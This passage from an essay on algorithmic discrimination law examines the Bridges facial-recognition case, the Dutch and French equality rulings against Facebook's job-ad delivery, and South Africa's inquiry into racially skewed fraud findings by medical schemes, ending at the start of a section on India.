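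### The police force that did not check

British public bodies must look for disparities before anyone sues. The public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act requires them to give "due regard" to three aims. LOTI's *Equalities Duties for Data in the Public Sector* summarises these as ending discrimination, promoting equality and improving relations between groups. Parliament created the original race equality duty after the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, found institutional racism in the police.

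The Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the force had breached this duty in its trials of live facial recognition. The force put cameras on vehicles and posts at public events. Software measured each passing face, compared it with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and raised an alert if the similarity score passed a threshold. An officer then compared the two pictures and decided whether to act. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had been within range of the cameras twice in Cardiff, once in a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition.

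The lower court had rejected his equality argument partly because it saw no evidence that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal did not find that the software was biased, but it said that the lower court's reasoning put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking information about possible bias. An authority must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know about a policy's effects, though it need not do the impossible. The force argued that it was only running a trial of the software, but the judges thought that checking its effects was, if anything, more important at that stage.

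The officer's check did not satisfy the duty either. People also misidentify strangers, and the force could not tell from checking each alert whether the software produced more false alerts for some groups.

A police constable had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. He classed 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the false ones as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias. The court replied that he did not know who had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. His figures imply about 205 false alerts for white north Europeans and three for everyone else. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people, those same alerts would fit very different error rates:

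| People scanned who were not "white north European" | Their false alert rate | False alert rate for white north Europeans |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.21% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.23% |

The force could not recover the missing totals because the system deleted unmatched faces immediately to protect privacy. The court accepted this but held that the software could still have a built-in bias and that someone needed to test for it.

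### Why the vendor's word was not enough

A manager from the supplier's group of companies told the court that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist giving evidence for Bridges, answered that without those details the force could not assess whether the training data was biased. The judges declined to settle this technical dispute. They faulted the force for never trying to satisfy itself about bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification". It had obtained the manager's statement only in response to the lawsuit. They said the supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but the police could not delegate their own duty.

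The judgment does not prescribe a particular test. Jain concentrated on the training data, but balanced training data does not guarantee equal error rates. A police force can measure the errors without seeing that data, by running the software at its own threshold on photographs of volunteers whose identity, sex and ethnicity it knows. A Home Office report of November 2025 covered a different system, the algorithm used to search the police national database, and found that its false match rate reached 9.9% for black women. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, cited the report in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

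A workable requirement would bar public bodies from using such a system until they have error rates for each group, measured independently at the threshold they intend to use. Trade secrecy does not prevent this if the contract allows testing. The equality duty does not cover ordinary private employers, so *Bridges* would bind a council that ranks job applicants with a model but not a supermarket that uses the same model.

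### The Commission on AI and proxy data

The EHRC has tried to get these questions asked earlier. Its *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2025) explains how the equality duty applies to AI and gives public bodies in England a checklist. In November 2025 the EHRC (2025) promoted its guidance on the equality duty and data protection as a way to consider equality before deciding to commission or use AI. That is the best time to ask them, because a buyer can still turn down a supplier that refuses testing.

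The EHRC had revised that guidance in 2024 to include examples of proxy data, meaning information that can stand in for a protected characteristic. In autumn 2026 its AI compliance lead, Claire Lesko, discussed proxies in a talk on job advertising. The ODI's event notice, *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, lists current employer, education and group membership as attributes that look neutral but can act as proxies. Advertising tools that use these attributes can steer women towards care and administrative work and men towards better-paid technical jobs. The EHRC has raised this risk with LinkedIn and made recommendations for platforms that offer such tools. Under *Essop*, a woman challenging one of these tools would need to show that the targeting put women, including her, at a disadvantage, but not that "current employer" was acting as a proxy for sex. Finding the proxy still helps the platform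 know what to change.

Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC has strong powers to examine the data behind a discriminatory outcome but too little capacity. Its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. It did support an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him, and she said he could not have afforded to go to court without that help. The committee's final report, also called *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticises developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks. It recommends that the law place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In *Bridges*, that responsibility fell on the police, who had not seen the training data and whose supplier would not release the details.

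## Netherlands and France: Facebook's delivery of job advertisements

Meta, Facebook's owner, both built and runs the algorithm that delivers job advertisements on Facebook, whereas the police in *Bridges* ran software that a company had built for others to use. An employer writes an advertisement and sets a broad audience, and the algorithm picks which people in that audience see it. In 2025 the Dutch and French equality bodies each found that this algorithm discriminates indirectly on the basis of sex, even though the employer may have asked Facebook to include every adult. Both bodies applied a test that the Court of Justice of the European Union has developed since the 1980s.

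### The European test

Bilka, a German department store chain, excluded most part-time staff from its occupational pension, and most of its part-timers were women. The company said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers avoided late afternoons and Saturdays. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the Court of Justice held that an employer can justify such a policy only if it meets "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and is both appropriate and necessary for meeting it. Even a shop short of Saturday staff would have to show that withholding pensions helps it get them, and that it could not solve the problem by putting Saturdays on everyone's rota.

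Later EU directives define indirect discrimination in similar wording. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), a case about electricity meters, the Court of Justice of the European Union examined each element of that definition, from the neutral practice to the necessity of the means.

In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ hung every meter in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, on pylons at a height of six to seven metres, but in other districts it put them at 1.70 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in Gizdova mahala, thought the company was overcharging her but could not read her meter. The court held that she could complain even though she is not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. A swap test, which changes only an individual customer's ethnicity,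 would have found no discrimination, because Nikolova's meter would have been at the same height if she were Roma.

A practice is "apparently neutral" if it looks neutral at first glance. CHEZ said it had chosen districts where people often tampered with meters or connected themselves illegally, and that criterion does not mention ethnicity. But the court held that a neutral criterion must be "different from and not equivalent to" the protected characteristic, a limit that matters for algorithms.

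It is enough that the practice mainly disadvantages people of a particular origin, even if the disadvantage is not especially serious or obvious. Nobody had figures for how many Roma lived in the district, but both sides accepted that CHEZ raised meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. A claimant also does not have to prove that the company acted because of ethnicity.

The court accepted CHEZ's aims of preventing fraud, protecting people from injury and keeping the supply reliable. However, the company had produced no evidence of tampering and called it "common knowledge". The court held that CHEZ had to prove that the tampering had happened and explain why a major risk remained so many years later. Raising the meters probably deterred tampering, so the measure seemed appropriate. It was less clearly necessary, because the Bulgarian equality commission said other suppliers had brought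 their meters back down and found other ways to stop theft. Cox (2015), who represented Nikolova, reports that customers paid 95% of charges in another mainly Roma district, where the supplier EVN kept meters at a normal height.

Even if no alternative worked as well, the Bulgarian court would still have to weigh CHEZ's aims against the harm, including the insult of treating a whole district as potential thieves when most residents had done nothing wrong. The Court of Justice left the final assessment to the Bulgarian judges but made it fairly clear that it expected them to find the practice unjustified.

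### Who has to prove what

CHEZ might also have discriminated directly. The court said it is enough for direct discrimination that ethnic origin "determined the decision" to raise the meters. Companies rarely admit to such a reason, so the outcome depends heavily on when the burden of proof shifts.

The court listed several facts that could shift the burden of proof to CHEZ. The company raised meters only in Roma districts, and it had asserted in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering. It gave the judge no evidence for this when asked. It had also imposed the measure on everyone in the district, whatever they had done, and kept it in place for years. If the Bulgarian court found these facts sufficient, CHEZ would have to prove that the ethnic make-up of the districts played no part in its decision. National courts must also make sure a company cannot defeat a claim by refusing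 to disclose information.

Rejected applicants rarely have such facts, and the company may lack them too. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, points out that a bank may not know that its automated system refuses loans to a disproportionate share of women. Facebook is easier to investigate because anyone can buy an advertisement there, and Facebook tells the buyer who saw it.

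### The experiment

In 2021 Global Witness, an international campaign group, advertised real jobs in the United Kingdom without choosing an audience by sex. It repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2023. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* (2023) describes the Dutch part, which ran from 22 March to 23 April. The group placed nine advertisements with gender-neutral wording, each linking to a real vacancy on the job site Indeed, and asked Facebook to show them to residents of the Netherlands aged 18 or over.

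The British figures below come directly from Global Witness. The others come from its 2023 announcement, which the news site Ekklesia carried. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, says Global Witness got its 2023 data from Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for advertisers.

| Where the advertisement ran | Job | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
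| United Kingdom, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| France, 2023 | Psychologist | 12% men |
| France, 2023 | Pilot | about 25% women |
| Six countries pooled, 2023 | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries pooled, 2023 | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

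The pooled figures combine data from France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, so they don't give the rate for any one country.

If equal numbers of Dutch men and women use Facebook, a woman was about 32 times as likely as a man to see the receptionist advertisement, and a man was nearly four times as likely as a woman to see the one for a chef. The real ratios depend on how many men and women were online at the time. Price may also matter, since Facebook auctions its advertising space and other advertisers may bid more to reach one sex. But these factors should shift the audience for every advertisement in roughly the same direction. Global Witness requested the same Dutch audience for both jobs, yet Facebook showed the receptionist advertisement mostly to women and the chef advertisement mostly to men, so the job itself almost certainly affected who saw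 each advertisement.

American researchers had found the same pattern in 2019. Xenidis (2021) recounts in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination* that they too gave Facebook the same target audience for different job advertisements. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs to an audience that was 85% women, and advertisements for taxi driver jobs to an audience that was 75% black.

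### How a small difference in clicks becomes a large one in exposure

When Global Witness published its British results, a Facebook spokesperson replied that the system tries to show people the advertisements "they will be most interested in". That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the size of the gaps. Suppose 3% of women and 2% of men who see a receptionist advertisement click on it. A system designed to maximise clicks does best by showing the advertisement only to women, even though men are two-thirds as likely to click. It then collects hardly any data on men, so it is unlikely to detect that many of them would have applied.

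This kind of learning was central to the Dutch decision. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, petitioned the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in 2023. In judgment 2025-17, of 18 February 2025, the Institute found prohibited indirect discrimination on the ground of sex. The petitioners' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that the Institute classed the display of job advertisements as a service. Meta Ireland, which provides that service in Europe, therefore had to comply with Dutch equal treatment law itself, whatever the employers intended.

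The petitioners could not inspect the algorithm, but the Institute agreed that their experiment raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, quotes the Institute's finding that Meta had acknowledged that "the gender data point can be part of the algorithm". Meta had not refuted that this data could promote stereotyping. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds that the algorithm learns from users' clicks, which can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it.

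The Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its advertising algorithm, investigate how far it reinforces stereotypes, and take measures to neutralise the effect. Meta had not shown that it did so. The ruling goes further than *Bridges*, where the duty to investigate applied to a police force because it was a public body.

The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar result on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination, as HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave them three months, until early 2026, to act.

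Meta declined to comment on the Dutch decision and, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, rejected the French one. It had earlier defended itself by saying that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. That restriction applies in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, but it does not prevent unequal delivery, since the audiences for Global Witness's advertisements were unbalanced by gender even though Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender.

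Neither decision is binding. Experts told Dotto that a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the dispute went further. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker said the findings could lead the data protection regulator to impose fines or order changes to the algorithm.

### Could Meta justify the algorithm?

A court would probably accept that showing people relevant advertisements is a legitimate aim. Scholars disagree about whether accurate predictions are enough to make the means appropriate. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues that an algorithm with predictive power will usually outperform any human alternative, so its user can claim that nothing less discriminatory works as well. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, objects that a model's predictions may be accurate only because the world is unequal. If managers favour men, a model can correctly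 predict that men will win promotion. She thinks courts could require employers to explain why the features a model relies on suit the aim. The same objection applies to predictions of clicks, since past segregation in the job market affects which jobs people think are meant for them.

Necessity looks like the harder element for Meta. In 2022 it settled a US Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements by agreeing to build a new delivery system. Dotto reports that Meta has since modified its algorithm for housing, employment and credit advertisements in the United States, and that Global Witness finds it "outrageous" that the company did not do so everywhere. The American system is equivalent to the lowered meters in *CHEZ*. Meta could argue that this system works worse or costs too much, but it would need evidence.

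### What monitoring would involve

A workable version of the Dutch duty would require Meta to record, for each job advertisement, how many women and men were eligible and online, how many of each saw it, and what Meta did if the proportions differed. The auditor would have to compare results by occupation, because overall totals can hide differences between occupations. If receptionist advertisements are shown to an audience that is 97% women, and mechanic advertisements are shown equally often to an audience that is 97% men, women and men see the same number of job advertisements overall.

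"Neutralise" is less precise. Meta could stop feeding users' sex into the algorithm, but the pages people follow and the advertisements they click on would still reveal much about it. Meta could instead adjust the delivery of each advertisement until its viewers match the eligible audience. That would probably work better, but it would require using people's sex to correct the result, a problem the Institute had already encountered in the case of the dating app Breeze.

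### Direct or indirect discrimination

France's Défenseur des droits called the discrimination indirect, although its finding describes people being treated differently "because of their gender", which is close to the ordinary definition of direct discrimination. The classification could decide a court case, because EU law allows only a few exceptions for direct discrimination, and getting more clicks is not one of them.

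Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some biases in widely used systems may be direct discrimination, although most lawyers treat biased algorithms as a matter of indirect discrimination. Under *CHEZ*, it is enough that a protected characteristic determined the treatment, even if nobody felt any hostility. Their argument is strongest where a model uses sex as an input and gives different results because of it. Meta's admission about gender data brings it close to this situation. Meta could help settle the matter by switching the sex recorded in a sample of profiles and checking whether the same people still get the receptionist advertisement.

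If Meta removed sex from the inputs but the algorithm inferred it from other data, a court might still find direct discrimination. European courts have sometimes treated a proxy for sex as if it were sex. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct discrimination, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the British case *James v Eastleigh* (1990) a classic example. A council gave free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, although the council had no wish to disadvantage men.

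Pregnancy and the old pension ages are tied to sex by biology or by statute. The signals Facebook collects are tied to it much more loosely. Some men follow pages about hairdressing, so following one is not equivalent to being a woman. But several hundred signals combined might predict sex almost perfectly, and *CHEZ* does not specify how close the match has to be. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose that a court first ask whether the data can stand in for the protected characteristic, and then whether the model uses the data that way. Meta could investigate both questions, but an outside tester with only Ad Manager figures could not.

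Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, draw the distinction differently. They would call discrimination direct if the decision-maker regards a protected characteristic as a reason for treating someone adversely. An algorithm does not regard anything as a reason, so on their account most learned patterns would presumably count as indirect discrimination unless someone at the company regarded the characteristic as such a reason. Xenidis thinks the problem is more fundamental, because direct discrimination depends on a causal link to a protected ground, while machine learning works with correlations. She would read the grounds more broadly, to cover the ways society produces disadvantage.

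The authorities have not been consistent either. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that the Court of Justice has blurred the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. It also describes how the Dutch data protection authority analysed a childcare benefits algorithm as indirect discrimination, even though nationality was an explicit input. That seems hard to defend, because the case for direct discrimination is strong if changing only someone's recorded nationality or sex changes the outcome. For patterns that merely track sex, the indirect test is the safer basis for a complaint, because the complainant does not have to show what the model inferred.

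Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act, and *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) criticises the reform draft for ignoring algorithmic discrimination. One of the paper's examples closely resembles the case of the Uber Eats driver whom the EHRC supported. The existing definitions may already cover such cases, and Kelly-Lyth would prefer legislators to reinforce them rather than replace them. She sees secrecy as the main obstacle and proposes compulsory impact assessments for algorithms. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems, but the Dutch complaint succeeded because a campaign group could buy advertisements and read the results.

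## South Africa: fraud detection by medical schemes

In 2019 black practitioners in South Africa complained that medical schemes, the country's non-profit health insurers, were targeting them for fraud investigations. A panel of lawyers then obtained the schemes' own records and compared the results by race, relying on the constitutional equality test from *Harksen v Lane* (1997). Doctors cannot test the schemes' fraud-detection software themselves, the way Global Witness tested Facebook by buying advertisements, because they cannot feed other doctors' claims into it to see whom it flags.

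### From differentiation to unfairness

When Jeanette Harksen's husband went bankrupt, insolvency law transferred her property to the officials handling his estate until she could prove that it was hers. She argued that this discriminated against the spouses of bankrupt people. The Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest court, set out four questions:

1. Does the rule differentiate between people, and does that differentiation have a rational connection to a legitimate government purpose? Without one, the rule fails at once.
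2. Does the differentiation amount to discrimination? It does if it is based on a ground that the constitution lists, such as race or sex. On any other ground, it does if the ground could impair people's dignity or harm them in a comparably serious way.
3. Is the discrimination unfair? The court presumes so for a listed ground. For any other ground, the complainant has to show it.
4. If the discrimination is unfair, can the state justify it as a reasonable limit on the right to equality?

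Unfairness depends mainly on how the rule affects people. The court considers the position in society of those affected, including any past disadvantage, then the purpose of the rule and how badly it harms their interests or dignity. In Harksen's case a narrow majority found discrimination but not unfairness. It reasoned that spouses of bankrupts were not a vulnerable group, that the law protected creditors, and that having to reclaim her property did not injure Harksen's dignity. In South Africa, then, a finding of "discrimination" does not by itself mean that anyone has broken the law.

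In *Pretoria City Council v Walker* (1998), the court applied the test to policies that did not mention race. The council charged households in the formerly white part of Pretoria for the water and electricity they used, while households in two black townships, which mostly had no meters, paid a flat rate. It also sued people who fell behind on payments in the formerly white area but not in the townships. Because apartheid had separated these areas by race, the court held that both policies discriminated indirectly. It accepted the flat rate as a fair temporary arrangement until the council installed meters, but found the selective debt collection unfair, even though Walker, a white resident, owed the money.

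The court also held that complainants need not prove intent, because indirect discrimination almost always has a purpose other than discrimination. The council could not use the fourth step, which covers only laws of general application, because its officials had adopted a practice rather than a law. A company's fraud model is not a law either, so a case against it would depend on whether the discrimination was fair.

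Parliament put these principles into the Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act of 2000, known as PEPUDA or the Equality Act. It binds private bodies as well as the state, though most workplace claims come under a separate statute. Once a complainant makes out an initial case, the respondent must prove that no discrimination took place. If there was discrimination on a listed ground, the respondent must prove that it was fair. Courts ask, among other things, whether the respondent used objective criteria "intrinsic to the activity concerned". Billing for 30 hours in one day would be such a criterion for a fraud investigator, but having many poor patients would not. Remedial measures fall under a separate test in section 9(2) of the constitution, which the court set out in *Van Heerden*.

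### How the schemes found practitioners guilty

The Medical Schemes Act allows a scheme that has overpaid a practitioner, or lost money through fraud or misconduct, to deduct the amount from later payments. Schemes audited up to three years of claims. They also moved some practitioners to "indirect payment", where the scheme pays the patient and the practitioner has to collect the fee from the patient. Practitioners said that schemes bullied them into signing acknowledgements of debt.

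The Council for Medical Schemes, the industry regulator, appointed three advocates to investigate. *Final Report of the Section 59 Investigation Panel* (Ngcukaitobi, Hassim and Williams, 2025) examines Discovery Health and Medscheme, which administer schemes, and the Government Employees Medical Scheme (GEMS). All three used software to flag suspected "fraud, waste and abuse", which ranges from organised fraud to honest coding mistakes. Discovery designed its own risk-rating tool, a contractor ran an IBM tool for GEMS, and Medscheme licensed a model from Fair Isaac. Tip-offs also triggered investigations. Staff then asked practitioners for more information and decided who was guilty.

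The panel's data listed only the practitioners whom each scheme had found guilty between 2012 and June 2019, not those whom the software had flagged and investigators had cleared. The data therefore shows the combined effect of software, tip-offs and investigators, but not which of them caused a disparity. It does not fully support news reports such as Jacaranda FM's *BHF rejects report, denies racial bias by medical schemes*, which stated that black practitioners were more likely to be "flagged and penalised".

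### Guessing race from surnames

The records did not include race, so the panel's statistician, Zaid Kimmie, inferred it from surnames. He put black African, Indian and coloured practitioners in one group, "black", and everyone else in another. Addresses would have been a worse guide, because most practitioners are middle class and live in similar areas. Discovery had also used names to classify its own data. Deloitte checked a sample and warned that nobody could measure the method's true accuracy with the available data.

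Kimmie classed a practitioner as non-black whenever the surname was unclear. He argued that this would make the disparity look smaller, and a simple example supports his argument. Suppose a scheme finds 100 of 1,000 black practitioners guilty and 50 of 1,000 others, so the true ratio of the rates is 2. If Kimmie mistakes 200 of the black practitioners for non-black, including 20 who were found guilty, the rates become 80 in 800 (10%) and 70 in 1,200 (5.8%), and the ratio falls to 1.7.

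This works only if the errors are unrelated to guilt. GEMS pointed out that hospitals and group practices have no race, and that Kimmie's default had put them in the non-black group. If schemes rarely found hospitals guilty, this default would have exaggerated the disparity. Kimmie removed about 6,500 practices with words such as "hospital" or "incorporated" in their names, and the overall ratios rose slightly for all three organisations. GEMS replied that Kimmie should have removed nearly 8,000 more, but it did not give the panel a list.

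An auditor of any model could use the same method, preferably after checking its guesses against the self-reported race of a random sample of people. A rule against models guessing ethnicity from names need not prevent this, provided the auditor uses the guesses only to compare groups and keeps them out of the system that makes decisions.

### What the risk ratios show

A risk ratio divides one group's rate by another's. If a scheme finds 6% of black practitioners and 4% of the others guilty, the ratio is 1.5. For the ratios in the table, Kimmie excluded corporate practices and sorted practitioners into ten bands to adjust for how many visits or claims each had with the scheme.

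| Year | GEMS | Medscheme | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.19 | – | 1.53 |
| 2013 | 1.35 | 3.96 | 1.61 |
| 2014 | 1.48 | 3.20 | 1.85 |
| 2015 | 1.81 | 7.12 | 1.99 |
| 2016 | 1.98 | 4.23 | 1.78 |
| 2017 | 2.21 | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| 2018 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 1.64 |
| 2019 (to June) | 2.02 | 2.88 | 1.48 |
| All years | 1.57 | 3.38 | 2.34 |
| All years, before adjusting for visits | 1.99 | 3.41 | 1.48 |

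Every annual figure is above 1, and chance is a very poor explanation for that. Discovery's adjusted total of 2.34 is higher than the figure for any single year, probably because combining the years inflated it, so the annual figures are a better guide.

A high ratio can also reflect a small absolute difference when the event is rare. Quadrupling a rate from 0.1% to 0.4% affects three more people per thousand, while raising a rate from 4% to 6% affects 20 more. Before 2016, Medscheme found only about 70 practitioners guilty each year, around 0.2% of the total, and Kimmie himself did not think the disparities of that period were particularly meaningful. The final report's tables give ratios and confidence intervals but not the number of guilty practitioners in each group, so readers cannot recompute these figures.

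The ratios vary widely by profession. For all years combined, with the same adjustments, Medscheme's ratio was 9.4 for physiotherapists and 5.3 for psychologists. Discovery's was 5.1 for psychologists but 1.0 for paediatricians.

Ngcukaitobi and colleagues chose three extreme single-year results as examples, but two are weak because their 95% confidence intervals include 1. GEMS's ratio for dental therapists in 2014 was 3.27 (0.65 to 53), though over the whole period GEMS found black dental therapists guilty less often than others, if anything. Medscheme's ratio for anaesthetists in 2018 was 6.78 (0.64 to 145). The interval for the third example, Discovery's ratio of 3.77 for psychiatrists in 2017, stays above 1 (1.71 to 8.59).

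The 26 professions, three organisations and seven or eight years produce about 600 annual ratios, and some will be high by chance. A few of the printed ratios are in the hundreds of millions because one group had no guilty practitioners. The panel nevertheless recommended that schemes monitor the ratio for each profession every year. Annual monitoring could work for general practitioners, but for small professions the schemes should combine several years and publish the intervals.

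### What the panel found and did not find

In its interim report, published in January 2021, the panel concluded that the schemes had unfairly discriminated against black practitioners. It found no explicit racial bias in the algorithms, according to the news sites Moonstone and Bizcommunity. A swap test that changed only the surname on a set of claims would presumably have detected no bias either. The panel still considered the outcomes discriminatory, and under *Walker* lack of intent is no defence.

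The panel was more cautious about the law in its final report. It found as fact that the risk ratios show "racial discrimination against black service providers", but it stopped after the second *Harksen* question and did not decide whether that discrimination was unfair under the constitution or PEPUDA. It gave three reasons: much had changed since 2019, it wanted the schemes to adopt Kimmie's method, and a legal finding might lead to years of litigation.

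The panel did not decide any individual complaint or whether any practitioner was innocent, and it stressed that it was not calling the schemes racist. It accepted that submissions from hundreds of people could not prove a pattern by themselves, but gave them some weight because the statistics were consistent with them. The evidence in *Kanyinda* was a similar mix of testimony and statistics. SAnews' *Report finds racial bias in medical schemes* (2025) suggests the panel found that inequities continue, but the panel expressly declined to comment on outcomes after June 2019.

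Cape Argus (2025) reports that at the report's release, the panel's chair, Tembeka Ngcukaitobi, called the ratios highly probable indicators of discrimination but "not scientific certainties". That is a reasonable standard for an inquiry, since civil courts also decide on probabilities. The panel was less careful about causes when it wrote that with a p-value below 0.01, a ratio could probably "be attributed to the provider being black". A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not establish the cause, and Kimmie had described his result as a correlation.

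### The schemes' objections

Discovery and the other organisations offered several innocent explanations. The simplest was that black practitioners might have had more contact with a scheme's members and so more opportunities to bill wrongly. Kimmie tested this by adjusting for visits and claims. Differences in activity explained part of the disparity at GEMS, where the ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.57, and almost none at Medscheme. At Discovery the ratio rose, which suggests that these differences had been hiding part of the disparity. Discovery objected to how he made the adjustment, while the experts for GEMS and Medscheme accepted it.

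GEMS and Medscheme also said they had to investigate tip-offs and could not control who sent them. But the schemes still decided who was guilty, and leaving out the tip-offs does not remove the disparity. Medscheme's own figure for the disparity without them was 2.99. GEMS's expert calculated 1.30 for hotline cases and 1.24 for software cases.

Discovery's main argument was that practitioners it paid directly had more opportunity for fraud, and that this, rather than race, explained black practitioners' results. After adjusting for direct payment, tip-offs and the year, it put its ratio at 1.09. Its experts had also excluded 2017, the year with the largest disparity, as an outlier. Kimmie called that exclusion unsupportable.

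In 2019, Discovery paid 10,423 of 12,833 black practitioners directly (81%) and 17,297 of 26,611 others (65%), so black practitioners were 1.25 times as likely to be on direct payment. If Discovery found only directly paid practitioners guilty, and race made no difference among them, direct payment alone would produce a risk ratio of 1.25. If Discovery sometimes found other practitioners guilty too, direct payment would account for a smaller ratio.

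Kimmie's lowest overall ratio for Discovery was 1.37, with corporate practices included and no adjustment for visits. Dividing it by 1.25 gives 1.10, almost the same as Discovery's 1.09. So on the figures most favourable to Discovery, direct payment could explain most of the disparity, but only under an extreme assumption. It cannot explain the higher ratios that Kimmie found after adjusting for visits.

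Kimmie did not think an auditor should adjust for direct payment. A confounder is linked to both race and guilty findings but is not a consequence of race, whereas he argued that black practitioners are more often on direct payment because more of their patients cannot afford to pay first and claim later. If so, direct payment is part of how the disadvantage arises, and adjusting for it hides the disadvantage. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Mr Naeem's pay scale. The employer still had to justify the gap even though it had an innocent explanation.

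Discovery's evidence would have been more useful at the fairness stage. If direct payment makes fraud easier, a scheme may have good reason to examine directly paid practitioners more closely, and it could try to show that its checks are proportionate. The panel invited all three organisations to argue that their results were fair, but they mostly kept denying that there was any discrimination.

Medscheme's expert produced ratios of 1.35, 1.02, 1.01 and 0.88 by adding different variables. An audit standard should therefore require a deployer to choose its control variables in advance and explain why each one is not simply a consequence of race.

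Discovery also objected that Kimmie had assumed equal rates of wrongdoing. This objection is the hardest to answer with the panel's data. Suppose 10% of each group bills improperly, and a scheme catches 60% of the black offenders and 40% of the others. It will find 6% of black providers and 4% of other providers guilty, a ratio of 1.5, and everyone it punishes will be guilty. But the ratio will also be 1.5 if only 6% and 4% bill improperly and the scheme catches them all. The first scheme is acting much as Pretoria did when it sued only debtors in the white area, while the second may be acting fairly.

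The panel replied that it was fair to assume equal rates. That is a sensible starting point in law, but it does not show which of these two situations existed. A scheme could find out by auditing a random sample of practitioners, using reviewers who cannot see their names. Only the schemes have the necessary claims, and under PEPUDA they would have to prove fairness, so it is reasonable to expect them to carry out the audit.

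The Board of Healthcare Funders, which represents schemes and administrators, called the findings "fundamentally flawed" because of poor methodology. Its managing director, Katlego Mothudi, warned of "runaway fraud and corruption", Jacaranda FM reports. But the panel did not ask schemes to stop investigating fraud, and a scheme can reduce the disparity by catching offenders it currently misses.

### What happened afterwards

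The schemes had begun to change their systems before the final report. GEMS now allows ten working days instead of 48 hours to assess a tip-off, and Discovery set up a committee to separate fraud from honest billing errors. In April 2022 Medscheme replaced its software with a machine-learning system called DOTS. Medscheme says DOTS uses no racially identifying information and hides practitioners' details from staff until the system flags them. Hiding these details may prevent investigators from choosing targets by surname, but billing patterns can still act as proxies for race. Medscheme did not tell the panel what data DOTS uses, though it offered to explain the system.

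Ngcukaitobi and colleagues recommended complete transparency about such software. Discovery had argued that publishing its algorithms would help fraudsters avoid detection. As a fallback, the panel proposed giving the regulator full access, so that an outsider could check the system without revealing the details to fraudsters. It also wanted schemes to warn practitioners early about billing problems and to reconsider the three-year audits.

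The health minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, received the report on 7 July 2025. He told MPs that his department would take legal advice on redress and on possible changes to the Medical Schemes Act, according to Jacaranda FM's *Motsoaledi says ‘no excuse’ for racial bias by medical schemes*. Members of the health committee asked what the regulator was doing about the problem, according to the Parliament of South Africa. Health bodies told Daniels (2025) that the real test would be whether anyone carried out the recommendations. The regulator can reject them, and a practitioner who wants a ruling on unfairness must still go to court.

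## India: identity checks that require blinking

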